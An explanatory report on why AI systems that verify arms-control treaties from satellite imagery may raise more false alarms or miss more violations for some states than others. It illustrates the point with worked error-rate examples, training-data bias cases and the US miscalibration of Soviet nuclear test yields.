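# Unequal error rates of AI treaty verifiers across states

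## What does an AI treaty verifier do, and what counts as an error?

An AI verifier is a machine-learning system that examines imagery, sensor data or documents for signs that a state is breaking an agreement, such as one that caps missiles, bans nuclear tests or keeps civilian uranium out of weapons. People may review its output. The verifier makes an error when it flags a state that is complying or misses a real violation. Either error may happen more often with one state than with another, for instance if developers trained the system mostly on pictures of a single country. Researchers have published little on treaty verifiers' error rates for individual states, so most of the evidence about the size of such gaps comes from comparable systems, such as ordinary image recognition.

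### How states monitor a treaty

Monitoring starts with each party declaring what weapons it has and where they are, which the other party then checks. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes how the checking worked. Twice a year the parties exchanged data on their weapons and launchers. Between exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as a new launcher leaving the factory. Such messages travel between the US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes as a secure channel open around the clock. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. Up to ten were to bases with deployed weapons, where they chose launchers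 and counted the warheads on them, and up to eight were to places such as storage sites, repair facilities and test ranges. Each side also watched the other with its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means, and the treaty barred interference with them.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) distinguishes safeguards from arms control verification, which outsiders often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards inside a state to detect in good time any diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons. Arms control verification takes place between states that have agreed to limit their forces or testing. It can be very intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the sensor network for the nuclear test ban. The distinction matters for AI because the publicly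 documented systems in daily use come from safeguards, while the sharpest disputes about fairness are likely to arise between rivals in arms control.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, the United States stopped supplying data in response, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described a stalemate in which Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time and Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than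 5,000 each. The three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks without a timetable and, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), announced no arms control talks.

Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, had published their proposal for this situation in November 2025. It omits on-site inspections because Russia objects to inspectors on its bases. The parties would keep New START's limits, resume data exchanges and notifications, and not interfere with each other's satellites. They would also adopt what Morić and Korda call cooperative technical means, which are steps that make a state's forces easier to observe from orbit, such as opening silo doors for a satellite pass or painting codes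 on bombers. The arrangement could be a treaty or an informal understanding, which might make it easier for China and others to join.

As evidence that remote monitoring can work, Morić and Korda cite a US government assessment from January 2025, which found with high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the treaty limits, although inspections had stopped years before. That assessment presumably drew on everything US intelligence had, so it is weak evidence about what an AI verifier could do with imagery that both sides share. Morić and Korda also concede that their scheme would at first be less likely to detect violations than a regime with inspectors, and that it could miss small-scale cheating. Without inspectors, the remote system and the people reading its output would have to resolve doubtful satellite pictures that an inspector under New START could sometimes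 settle by going to look.

### Where machine learning enters

In treaty verification, machine learning can find objects, classify them, detect change and flag declarations that do not fit other evidence.

The proposed system would find and classify aircraft at air bases. A satellite with synthetic aperture radar sends down microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it can make images at night and through cloud. An algorithm would pick out the aircraft in each radar image, sort them by type and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to the same base to read the codes on the aircraft. Remote inspectors would then compare those codes with the declared locations. Morić and Korda illustrate the method with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base.

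Finding objects across a whole country is a larger task. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, recalls how open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. People made that discovery, but an AI verifier could run the same kind of search continuously.

Change detection compares two radar passes over the same ground. Radar records the phase of each echo as well as its strength, and the phase shifts when the surface moves even slightly. If a truck drives over sand between passes, the two recordings no longer match along its tracks. Morić and Korda propose that algorithms scan the surroundings of warhead stores for such disturbances and alert inspectors to unusual activity. Göttsche and Glaser (2021), in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, describe the same division of labor for nuclear facilities generally, in which software raises an alert and an analyst then evaluates it.

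A state's declaration may be correct about every nuclear site it lists but leave one out, and traces of the missing site may appear in scientific papers, satellite images or trade records. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, report that the IAEA uses machine learning on such open sources to check whether declarations are complete. They also list the need for large, unbiased datasets among the things to consider before using machine learning. A related difficulty in NTI's *Signals in the Noise*, a project on spotting illicit nuclear trade in public records, was that trade patterns and the amount of available data differ between regions.

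### What is in use at the end of 2026

The clearest working example is in the European Union's nuclear safeguards. Cameras in nuclear installations record what happens between inspections, and inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear safeguards authority, later review the footage in Luxembourg. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), a new tool can cut the number of events that need focused manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11. Euratom is now rolling it out across the EU, and its inspectors still decide the outcome of each review. One particular problem in this field is the lack of pretrained models for this kind of surveillance image, according to *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models* by Rocha, Ruuska and colleagues.

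The IAEA uses AI, but still treats much of that use as something to develop. The agency's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* summarizes a workshop it held in January 2025 to explore what AI could add to safeguards. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists analytics based on machine learning among the capabilities for which the agency is seeking resources. *FATCAT*, a research project, pairs image-and-text models with human reviewers to speed up the IAEA's surveillance work.

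Monitoring without access already happens. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Four days later, the IAEA (2026) informed Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan associated with enriched uranium. Such traffic is a reason to ask questions but does not establish a violation, and the same would be true of most of what an AI verifier flags.

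As far as is publicly known, AI verification of arms control between rivals is still a proposal, though the intelligence agencies that run national technical means disclose little about their methods. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (SCSP, 2026), a US policy study, regards change detection and the continuous monitoring of objects as proven uses of computer vision, but finds that US intelligence and defense organizations still rely mainly on people to read imagery. *China develops world's first nuclear warhead detector to identify decoys* (Donlon, 2025) reports that Chinese scientists are working on a different task, using deep learning to tell real warheads from fakes. Their scheme required access to highly sensitive warhead data. In June 2026, *New Special Collection on Nuclear Verification in ZeFKo* (VeSPoTec, 2026) still listed the role of AI in verification among the questions for researchers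 to examine.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

An AI verifier works through a long series of checks. One check might be of one radar image of one air base on one day. For each check, the system produces a score, which is higher when the signs of a violation are stronger. The operators choose a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm.

The false alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that the verifier flags. The miss rate is the share of real violations that it fails to flag, and the detection probability is one minus the miss rate. For a given system, raising the threshold for flagging a case reduces false alarms but increases misses. The right threshold therefore depends on what the parties are willing to tolerate and pay for. Göttsche and Glaser make this point about networks that sample the air for traces of secret nuclear work. The cost of these networks depends strongly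 on the detection probability and false alarm rate that the operators accept.

Misidentifying an object does not always cause a treaty error. Suppose a state has declared twelve bombers at a base. If the algorithm mistakes a tanker aircraft for a bomber, it counts thirteen and raises a false alarm. If there is a thirteenth bomber and the algorithm mistakes it for a tanker, the count matches the declaration and the verifier misses a violation. If the algorithm confuses two types of helicopter, the mistake does not affect the verifier's finding, because the treaty does not limit helicopters. Image-recognition accuracy is therefore only indirect evidence about treaty errors, and how the two are related depends on what the treaty's rules count.

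Two more quantities help in judging how reliable an alarm is. The base rate is the share of examined cases that are real violations. The predictive value is the share of alarms that are real violations. It is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate, but the two can differ greatly.

### Ten thousand checks

Suppose a verifier makes 10,000 checks in State A, 10 of which involve real violations, so the base rate is 0.1%. The verifier detects 90% of violations, so it finds 9 of the 10. Its false alarm rate is only 1%, but it still flags about 100 of the 9,990 compliant cases. Only 9 of its roughly 109 alarms are therefore real, which gives a predictive value of about 8%.

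Now the parties use the same verifier in State B, with the same numbers of checks and violations. It detects violations equally well there, but its false alarm rate is 3%.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real violations | 10 | 10 |
| Violations detected | 9 | 9 |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 3% |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 300 |
| Predictive value | about 8% | about 3% |

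The general formula is

predictive value = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the detection probability and f the false alarm rate. When violations are rare, b is tiny and the false alarms dominate the sum below the line. Tripling f then cuts the predictive value to roughly a third. If State A had 100 violations among its 10,000 checks, the same verifier would produce 90 true alarms and 99 false ones, and nearly half of its alarms would be real.

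These figures are invented, but a low base rate of violations is a reasonable assumption. Morić and Korda observe that even on-site inspections rarely uncover direct violations. An AI verifier that checks every base on every satellite pass would examine far more compliant cases than any team of inspectors, so even a small false alarm rate would produce frequent false alarms.

### What human review can and cannot repair

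A sensible government would have analysts review each alarm before accusing a rival, and they could dismiss most of the 300 false alarms in State B before any diplomat heard of them. Reviewing State B's alarms would take nearly three times as long as reviewing State A's. Analysts who find that 97 of every 100 alarms from State B are false may also start to take all of them less seriously, including the three real ones.

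Review cannot do the same for misses, because analysts only open images that trigger an alarm. The tenth violation in each state scored below the threshold, so no analyst sees it. Nobody watching the daily workload would notice an increase in misses either. If the detection probability in State A fell from 90% to 60%, the verifier would miss four violations instead of one, but the total number of alarms would only fall from about 109 to about 106.

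The Euratom tool raises the same issue, because about 689 of every 700 events no longer receive focused manual review. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still catches everything that matters, after lengthy testing and validation with the inspectors. Confidence in that claim has to rest on the testing, since reviewing the remaining 11 events cannot show whether the tool missed a relevant one among the 689.

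Other evidence may still expose a missed violation. Morić and Korda expect verification to rely on inconsistencies that build up over a long period, and a satellite would have many chances to detect a large secret deployment. If each pass had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing it, three passes would all miss it only one time in a thousand. But the passes may not be independent. A verifier that fails to recognize a certain kind of shelter on one pass will probably fail on the next. If only one state builds such shelters, repeated passes will help least in that state.

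### Who bears each error?

A false alarm first affects the monitored state, which has to answer questions, perhaps expose a facility it would rather keep covered, and live under suspicion in the meantime. Morić and Korda consider a refusal to cooperate or clarify to be a better indicator of non-compliance than inspection findings. That is plausible when requests are few and well founded. But a state that receives three times as many groundless requests has more occasions to lose patience and refuse one, and its rival may take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

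A miss harms the rival, which plans its own forces believing that the limits are holding. A monitored state that is cheating gains from the miss, and one that is complying loses nothing directly. State B would therefore object to a verifier that raises too many false alarms about it, while State A would object to one that misses too many of State B's violations. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state is both monitored and monitoring, so each has an interest in both error rates, on its own territory and on the other's.

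## Why would one verifier err more often on one state's facilities?

An AI verifier learns patterns from examples that people have labeled, such as radar images of air bases with every bomber marked, and uses them to score new cases. If most of the examples came from one country, the patterns may fit another country's bases poorly. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. Adding training images from the underrepresented country would reduce the resulting gap in error rates but not eliminate it, because some forces are harder to observe than others.

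### Two states under one threshold

Suppose that a verifier's scores for compliant sites in State A follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0, and its scores for violations follow another with a mean of 3. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The operators set the threshold for flagging a site at 2. The false alarm rate is the share of compliant sites that score above 2, which is 2.3%. The miss rate is the share of violations that score below 2, which is 15.9%.

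State B supplied few of the training examples. Some harmless features of its compliant sites resemble violations in State A, so these sites score 0.5 on average. Its real violations resemble the training examples less closely and average only 2.5. At the same threshold, State B's false alarm rate is 6.7% and its miss rate is 30.9%. If each state had 10 real violations in 10,000 checks, State A would face about 227 false alarms and State B about 667.

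The general formulas are

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ((t − c) / s)

miss rate = Φ((t − v) / s)

where t is the threshold, c and v are the mean scores of compliant sites and violations, s is the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Unfamiliarity can move the curves in other ways too, with different results:

| Case (threshold 2) | Compliant mean | Violation mean | Standard deviation | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
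|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| State B, curves closer together | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Both curves higher | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Both curves lower | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| Wider curves | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 9.1% | 25.2% |

When both of a state's curves are half a point higher than State A's, the common threshold alone causes the gap in error rates. A threshold of 2.5 for that state would reproduce State A's rates exactly. No threshold can do this for State B, because its curves overlap more. A threshold of 2.5 would lower State B's false alarm rate to 2.3%, but the verifier would then miss half of all violations. A threshold of 1.5 would cut the miss rate to 15.9% but raise the false alarm rate to 15.9% as well.

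Real scores rarely follow such smooth curves. False alarms come from compliant sites with extreme scores, so a few unusual sites can affect the false alarm rate more than the average score does. The model therefore predicts the direction of a gap more reliably than its size.

### One-sided training sets

The most obvious cause is that the verifier was trained on few examples from that state, and military datasets can be extremely one-sided. In August 2023, researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found a Chinese dataset named Zhousidun on a public website for sharing training data. The name means "Zeus's Shield" and is a Chinese term for Aegis, the American system of radars and missiles that defends warships. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset as 608 pictures of American destroyers and allied destroyers and frigates,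 with boxes drawn around the ships' radars and missile launchers. The pictures came from media outlets, military websites and Google Earth. The uploader's account name pointed to ShanghaiTech University, but the maker could have been anyone from a naval scientist to an undergraduate, so the dataset doesn't prove how China's navy trains its systems.

Gupta and colleagues trained a standard object detector on the Zhousidun dataset. On the dataset's own test pictures, it scored 0.926 in mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the right objects and marks fewer wrong ones. They then built a computer model of an American destroyer at sea and rendered it from many angles. On these images the score fell to 0.45. The detector found only 26% of the radars and launchers, though 87% of the objects it marked were correct.

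The detector's errors were mostly misses, so that pattern resembles State B less than it resembles the case where both curves are lower. The comparison is loose because every rendered image contained a destroyer, which left little room for false alarms, and because some of the drop may come from the artificial look of the images. Still, it suggests that a state with unfamiliar forces may attract fewer accusations, not more, in which case its rival would have the stronger reason to complain.

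The score fell even though the rendered ship was an American destroyer of a class in the training pictures. A verifier based on Zhousidun might help check whether the United States and its allies respect a limit on shipborne launchers, but it would have no examples from which to learn the Chinese equivalents.

American data can consist mostly of foreign equipment. MSTAR is a long-standing US benchmark for recognizing military vehicles in radar images, and *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists the ten vehicle types that researchers normally use from it. Nine are Soviet designs, including the T-72 tank, and the tenth is an American bulldozer. More recently, the Chinese startup MizarVision published annotated satellite images of the American forces assembled for the 2026 war with Iran, according to IntelliNews' *China's high quality commercial satellites images upend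 the space-based intelligence balance*.

Each side naturally labels the forces that worry it, and this does little harm if each uses its own verifier only to watch the other. It becomes a problem when both adopt a verifier that one of them built, or when a government uses a system trained on Russian bases to monitor Chinese ones.

Differences in secrecy make the imbalance worse. Morić and Korda note that US agencies and laboratories publish photographs of their re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, while Russia and China share much less about their weapons. American hardware is therefore easier to document in training data assembled from public sources.

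Civilian datasets also have regional gaps. *VME* (2025) describes a dataset made because existing satellite datasets of vehicles neglected the Middle East. It has more than 4,000 image tiles from 54 cities in 12 countries, with over 100,000 labeled vehicles. Finding cars is not a treaty task, and a similar gap for missile launchers would be harder to fill. Developers can find plenty of cars in any city, but no state has 100,000 launchers, and those it has may spend most of their time under a roof.

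Developers could generate artificial images to make up for missing ones. Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues (2024) did this for nuclear sites in *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery*. They warn that when there is too little representative imagery of nuclear plants, the generated images tend to reflect existing preconceptions. A developer who knows only State A's plants could therefore produce thousands of images labeled "State B" that show variations on State A's plants.

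Sara Al-Sayed, who co-wrote that paper, now works on the problem at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. Her staff profile, *Sara Al-Sayed*, describes her research on how biased training datasets might influence the interpretation of data on strategic weapons and so affect strategic stability. It also lists her 2026 journal article on machine-learning analysis of satellite images for trustworthy arms control verification. In October 2026 the group held a public event on the same technology, *Opportunities & Risks of AI-driven Satellite Computer Vision for Nuclear Weapons Monitoring*. The concern about stability extends beyond treaties, because a government that misreads a rival's forces may also misjudge what the rival is about to do.

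### Terrain, climate and building practice

Even a large set of training examples can mislead a detector if each kind of object always appears against the same background. Detectors that use MSTAR, a collection of radar images of vehicles, reach recognition rates above 99% under standard test conditions. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that they achieve this partly by recognizing the ground around the vehicle. The people who collected the data did not randomize the backgrounds, so a detector can use the background's texture to identify the type of vehicle. The standard test does not reveal this problem, because its images come from the same collection and differ from the training images by only two degrees in the radar's downward angle.

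A treaty verifier could err more often in one state because it has learned to rely on the landscape around a vehicle. Suppose that every missile launcher in its training set stands in a forest clearing in State A, and every ordinary truck stands on a paved lot. The verifier may then learn to treat clearings as a sign of launchers. In State B, where the army parks its launchers on desert gravel and loggers work in the forests, it would miss launchers and flag logging trucks.

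Building practice also varies, though less for some objects than for others. Morić and Korda point out that missile silos are an almost 70-year-old technology and fairly standard across countries, which helped analysts recognize them in countries that had not built them on a large scale before. Training on one state's silo fields should therefore carry over to other states better than it would for most objects. But American silo covers slide open horizontally, while Russian ones are hatches that swing upward. A verifier that learned to recognize an open silo by the shadow of a raised hatch would not find that shadow at an American base.

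China covered new silos with inflatable domes at a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometers. According to an account published by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the domes protected the silos from extreme desert weather and also hid them from satellite analysts. A verifier trained only on images of bare construction sites may miss the covered silos. If developers then add the domes as a sign of silos, it may start to flag tennis courts, which similar domes cover in winter. The domes are also awkward for diplomacy, because a state can defend them as a sensible response to its climate even if they defeat the verifier.

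How well radar detects changes at a site depends partly on the ground. Undisturbed compacted sand returns nearly the same signal on each satellite pass, but Morić and Korda note that other surfaces are less consistent. Growing plants or fresh snow can change the signal without any human activity. If a weapons store were snowy or overgrown, its scores would vary more, as in the last row of the table, and both kinds of error would increase.

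*Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets* describes software that extracts buildings from satellite images to support nuclear verification. The software found most of the structures of interest, with some false positives, and the paper calls the approach transferable to monitoring worldwide. That is plausible for an object as general as a building, but it would be a riskier assumption for deciding what a building is for. Only error counts from several countries could confirm it.

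### What the sensors deliver

A detector's error rate can depend on the angle from which a sensor views an object. The Zhousidun detector found 31% of the radars and launchers when Gupta and colleagues rendered the destroyer from oblique angles, but 18% when they rendered it from nearly overhead, as a satellite would see it. If a treaty's satellites regularly view one state's ports from nearly overhead and another's from oblique angles, the miss rates could differ for that reason alone.

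Morić and Korda's bomber scheme relies on optical satellites to read the codes on the aircraft, and these satellites need a clear sky. Over a cloudy country, doubtful radar detections would therefore take longer to check optically. This delay means false alarms would stay unresolved for longer, but it does not change the radar algorithm's error rates.

Limited image resolution can raise a verifier's error rate even for a state that is otherwise easy to observe. B-52 bombers that can carry nuclear weapons have a fin about 30 centimeters long on each side of the fuselage. B-52s converted so that they cannot carry nuclear weapons lack these fins. In the sharpest widely sold satellite images, each fin would span about one pixel. A verifier that depends on such images could not reliably tell which B-52s count under a treaty, however many pictures of B-52s its developers collected. American reconnaissance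 satellites can resolve details of 10 centimeters or smaller, as a picture President Trump published in 2019 revealed. The size of the gap in error rates between states therefore depends on whose satellites supply the verifier's images.

Governments can also restrict satellite images. ISS Tracker's *Spatial data has become a weapon of war in the US-Iran war* reports that the satellite company Planet Labs limited imagery of Iran and other war zones at a government's request. A verifier that relies on commercial images would then have fewer recent examples from those countries to learn from and fewer chances to detect a violation there.

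### Labels from analysts who know one side better

Someone has to label which of the verifier's training examples show violations. Pluff and Nair, in *Don't Blame the Robots*, discuss how labeling can go wrong in nuclear security, where facilities might use AI to screen staff or recognize faces. When labels depend on subjective judgment, a system learns the beliefs of the people who assigned them. Pluff and Nair are concerned with discrimination between groups of people, but a verifier would learn its labelers' beliefs about states in the same way.

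Suppose analysts from State A label pictures of cranes beside missile silos to train a verifier. They know the maintenance schedule at home, so they label a crane there as routine. They don't have State B's schedule, so they cautiously label many of its cranes as possible missile loading. Morić and Korda acknowledge that a state could disguise missile loading as maintenance, so the picture alone often can't show which labels are correct. The verifier then learns to raise an alarm when a crane appears in State B's surroundings.

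More labels from the same analysts would only reinforce this error. The error is also harder to discover than a shortage of images, because if the same group labeled the test cases, the verifier's false alarms about State B will match those labels and count as correct detections. A test needs ground truth from another source, such as a record of what the crane was doing.

### Forces that are hard to observe by design

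States also choose weapons partly because they are hard for an enemy to find. The United States keeps its land-based intercontinental missiles in silos. Russia and China keep some of theirs in silos and put others on road-mobile launchers, large vehicles that can leave their bases and fire from elsewhere.

A silo is hard to build in secret. The hole for an American Minuteman missile is about 24 meters deep and produces some 1,100 cubic meters of earth, and the work requires special equipment. Factories for mobile launchers are also easy to watch, but a finished launcher usually sits inside a shelter at its base when it is not on patrol. A satellite can classify it by its size and number of axles only while it is in the open. Inspectors also had trouble under New START, because Russia had an hour after an inspection was announced before it had to lock down the base, which was often enough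 time to drive the launchers out. Morić and Korda accept that information gathered remotely would not give full confidence in the number or location of such launchers.

The score model gives an idea of the effect. An image of a closed shelter is the same whether the launcher inside is legal or not, so a hidden violation gets the same scores as a compliant site. The verifier will flag it only as often as it raises a false alarm, which is 2.3% of the time in State A's case. If 40% of a state's violations were hidden in this way and the rest were as visible as in State A, the overall miss rate would be

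0.4 × 97.7% + 0.6 × 15.9% ≈ 48.6%

Even if the verifier recognized every visible violation, it would still miss about 39% of all violations. It would raise no more false alarms at the state's compliant sites than before.

The layout of a state's forces can also affect false alarms. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 non-strategic nuclear weapons and far more places to store them than the United States, which has about 200. At equal false alarm rates, Russia would receive more false alarms because it would have more sites to check. Many of its regional stores are also fairly close to the garrisons of the units that would launch the weapons. Ordinary military traffic there might look like a transfer of warheads, which would raise the false alarm rate itself.

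### Which gaps would better data close?

These causes often act together, and measuring a gap in error rates does not show which of them produced it. One test is to add training examples from the disadvantaged state in steps and see whether the errors keep falling. Once they level off, any remaining gap probably comes from the sensors, the labels or the task. Expert analysts can also judge the same images. If they too err more often on State B's facilities, a lack of training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although software can sometimes use radar signals that people cannot read by eye.

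By this reasoning, adding pictures of upward-opening hatches, domes and desert parking lots should help a verifier that lacks them. Correcting slanted labels requires better information about the cases that developers already have. Seeing the B-52's fin requires a sharper sensor, and seeing a launcher in a closed shelter requires someone to open the door. The monitored state can refuse to open it, and so keep the verifier's miss rate on its facilities high.

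Even where more data would help, false alarms should be easier to reduce than misses. Satellites photograph State B's compliant sites every day, so developers can collect thousands of examples of what is normal there. Known violations are rare everywhere, and there may be none for State B. Developers would then have to use examples from other countries or generate artificial ones, which risks building in their own preconceptions. In the score model, new data might bring State B's compliant mean back to 0 but leave its violation mean at 2.5. The false alarm rate would fall to 2.3%, the same as in State A, but the verifier would still miss 30.9% of State B's violations.

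## Has a treaty monitor calibrated in one country misjudged another before?

Yes. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests with a formula derived mainly from its own tests in Nevada. Without a correction, the formula made a Soviet test look about three times as large as it was, and for years the government's correction was too small. The United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of likely treaty violations, although most of the seismic evidence indicated that it was complying. The formula involved no machine learning, but the case shows how a monitor can raise more false alarms about one state than about another.

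The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Both governments said they observed the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990.

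### From magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth. Seismometers thousands of kilometers away record them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how analysts turned these recordings into a yield. They first calculated a magnitude for each station:

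magnitude = log(A / T) + B

where A is the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds, T is the duration of one cycle of the wave, and B corrects for the distance to the explosion. Averaging over many stations evened out local effects. The analysts then converted the average magnitude into a yield with a second formula:

magnitude = a + b × log Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. The constants a and b have to come from explosions whose yield is already known. American analysts knew the yields of American tests and of some French tests in the Sahara, but the Soviet Union had announced very few of its own.

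The constant a depends on the rock that the waves pass through. Nevada lies in a geologically young region where the upper mantle is unusually hot and may be partly molten, and this hot rock absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly. An explosion there therefore produces a larger signal at distant stations than an equal explosion in Nevada. The calibration data also included French tests in Algeria, but these did not help because the mantle under that site is thought to be hot too.

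American scientists had evidence of the problem before the treaty existed. In 1965 the United States set off LONGSHOT, an 80-kiloton explosion, on an Alaskan island with colder rock beneath it than Nevada has. The Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). So the formula could misjudge an American test as badly as a Soviet one. The error depended on geology, and it differed between the two states only because the Soviet Union tested on cold rock and the United States had moved nearly all its testing to hot rock.

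### What a 150-kiloton Soviet test would have read

The constants that the US government used were classified, but seismologists later published formulas for both sites. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give them as

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a Soviet test exactly at the limit has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08. An analyst who assumes that the explosion took place in Nevada solves the second formula for Y:

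log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, so Y ≈ 467 kilotons

A legal test would thus have appeared to exceed the limit by a factor of three. The result depends little on the choice of formula. A second pair of formulas, in the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), gives about 420 kilotons.

A 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of 5.68, which a Soviet test could reach with only about 44 kilotons. Without a correction, every Soviet test between 44 and 150 kilotons would have raised a false alarm.

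Soviet tests, both legal and illegal, had magnitudes about 0.4 units higher than Nevada tests of the same yield. In the previous section's score model, this is the case where both of one state's curves are shifted toward higher scores than the other's. Raising the threshold for the Soviet Union, or subtracting a fixed amount from every Soviet magnitude, would have removed most of the gap.

### The accusations and their defense

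When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American network for monitoring nuclear tests, began to report Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction. But van der Vink and Paine report that the panel recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the government's correction at 0.2 magnitude units, although the evidence already supported at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk.

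The formulas from Khalturin and colleagues show how much this choice mattered:

| Correction subtracted from the Soviet magnitude | Reading for a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

Each tenth of a magnitude unit changes the yield estimate by a factor of about 1.3. The table doesn't establish which correction was right, because other researchers calculated magnitudes somewhat differently, but it shows that applying half a correction left a large error. In effect, the panel had accepted more false alarms to reduce misses. That preference is defensible for a monitoring state, but the Soviet Union bore the consequences. Policymakers also received the yield estimates as measurements, although the estimates already reflected that preference.

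The accusations were public from 1981. In a March 1987 report to Congress, the Reagan administration called a number of Soviet tests "a likely violation" of the treaty. Defenders of this charge had two main pieces of evidence. First, several explosions at Shagan River, the area within the Semipalatinsk site where the Soviet Union held its larger tests, had clearly higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. Second, the largest Soviet tests had grown about two years into the treaty, so if the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit before then, its later tests must have exceeded it.

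Officials also pointed to the uncertainty of seismic estimates. The government said its estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the readings for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators on test limits, told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might really have been 300. He thought tests of that size mattered because most warheads on Soviet intercontinental missiles had yields of around 500 kilotons by then. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal *Science*, also judged remote seismic methods too inaccurate to verify the limit effectively.

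The administration at times treated inaccuracy as evidence of cheating, when it was only a good reason to want a better instrument. In June 1988 a congressional committee asked William Burns, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to explain the finding of likely violations. He answered that the United States called violations likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

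### What the scientists answered

Seismologists could measure the bias without knowing any Soviet yields, because explosions also produce Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and Marsh, a defense analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, compared two yield estimates for each of 33 Soviet explosions. The estimates calculated from P waves with the Nevada formula were three to four times as large as those from Rayleigh waves. The estimates agreed once Evernden and Marsh subtracted about 0.35 units from the P-wave magnitudes for the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. Hot rock also delays P waves, and their travel times separately gave the same 0.45 correction for Semipalatinsk.

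With a correction of 0.35, the apparent violations were no larger than measurement error would produce. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and colleagues recalculated the yields of the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986. Their P-wave estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153, or 150 when surface waves were included where available. Sykes made the same case to a wider public in 1987 in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*.

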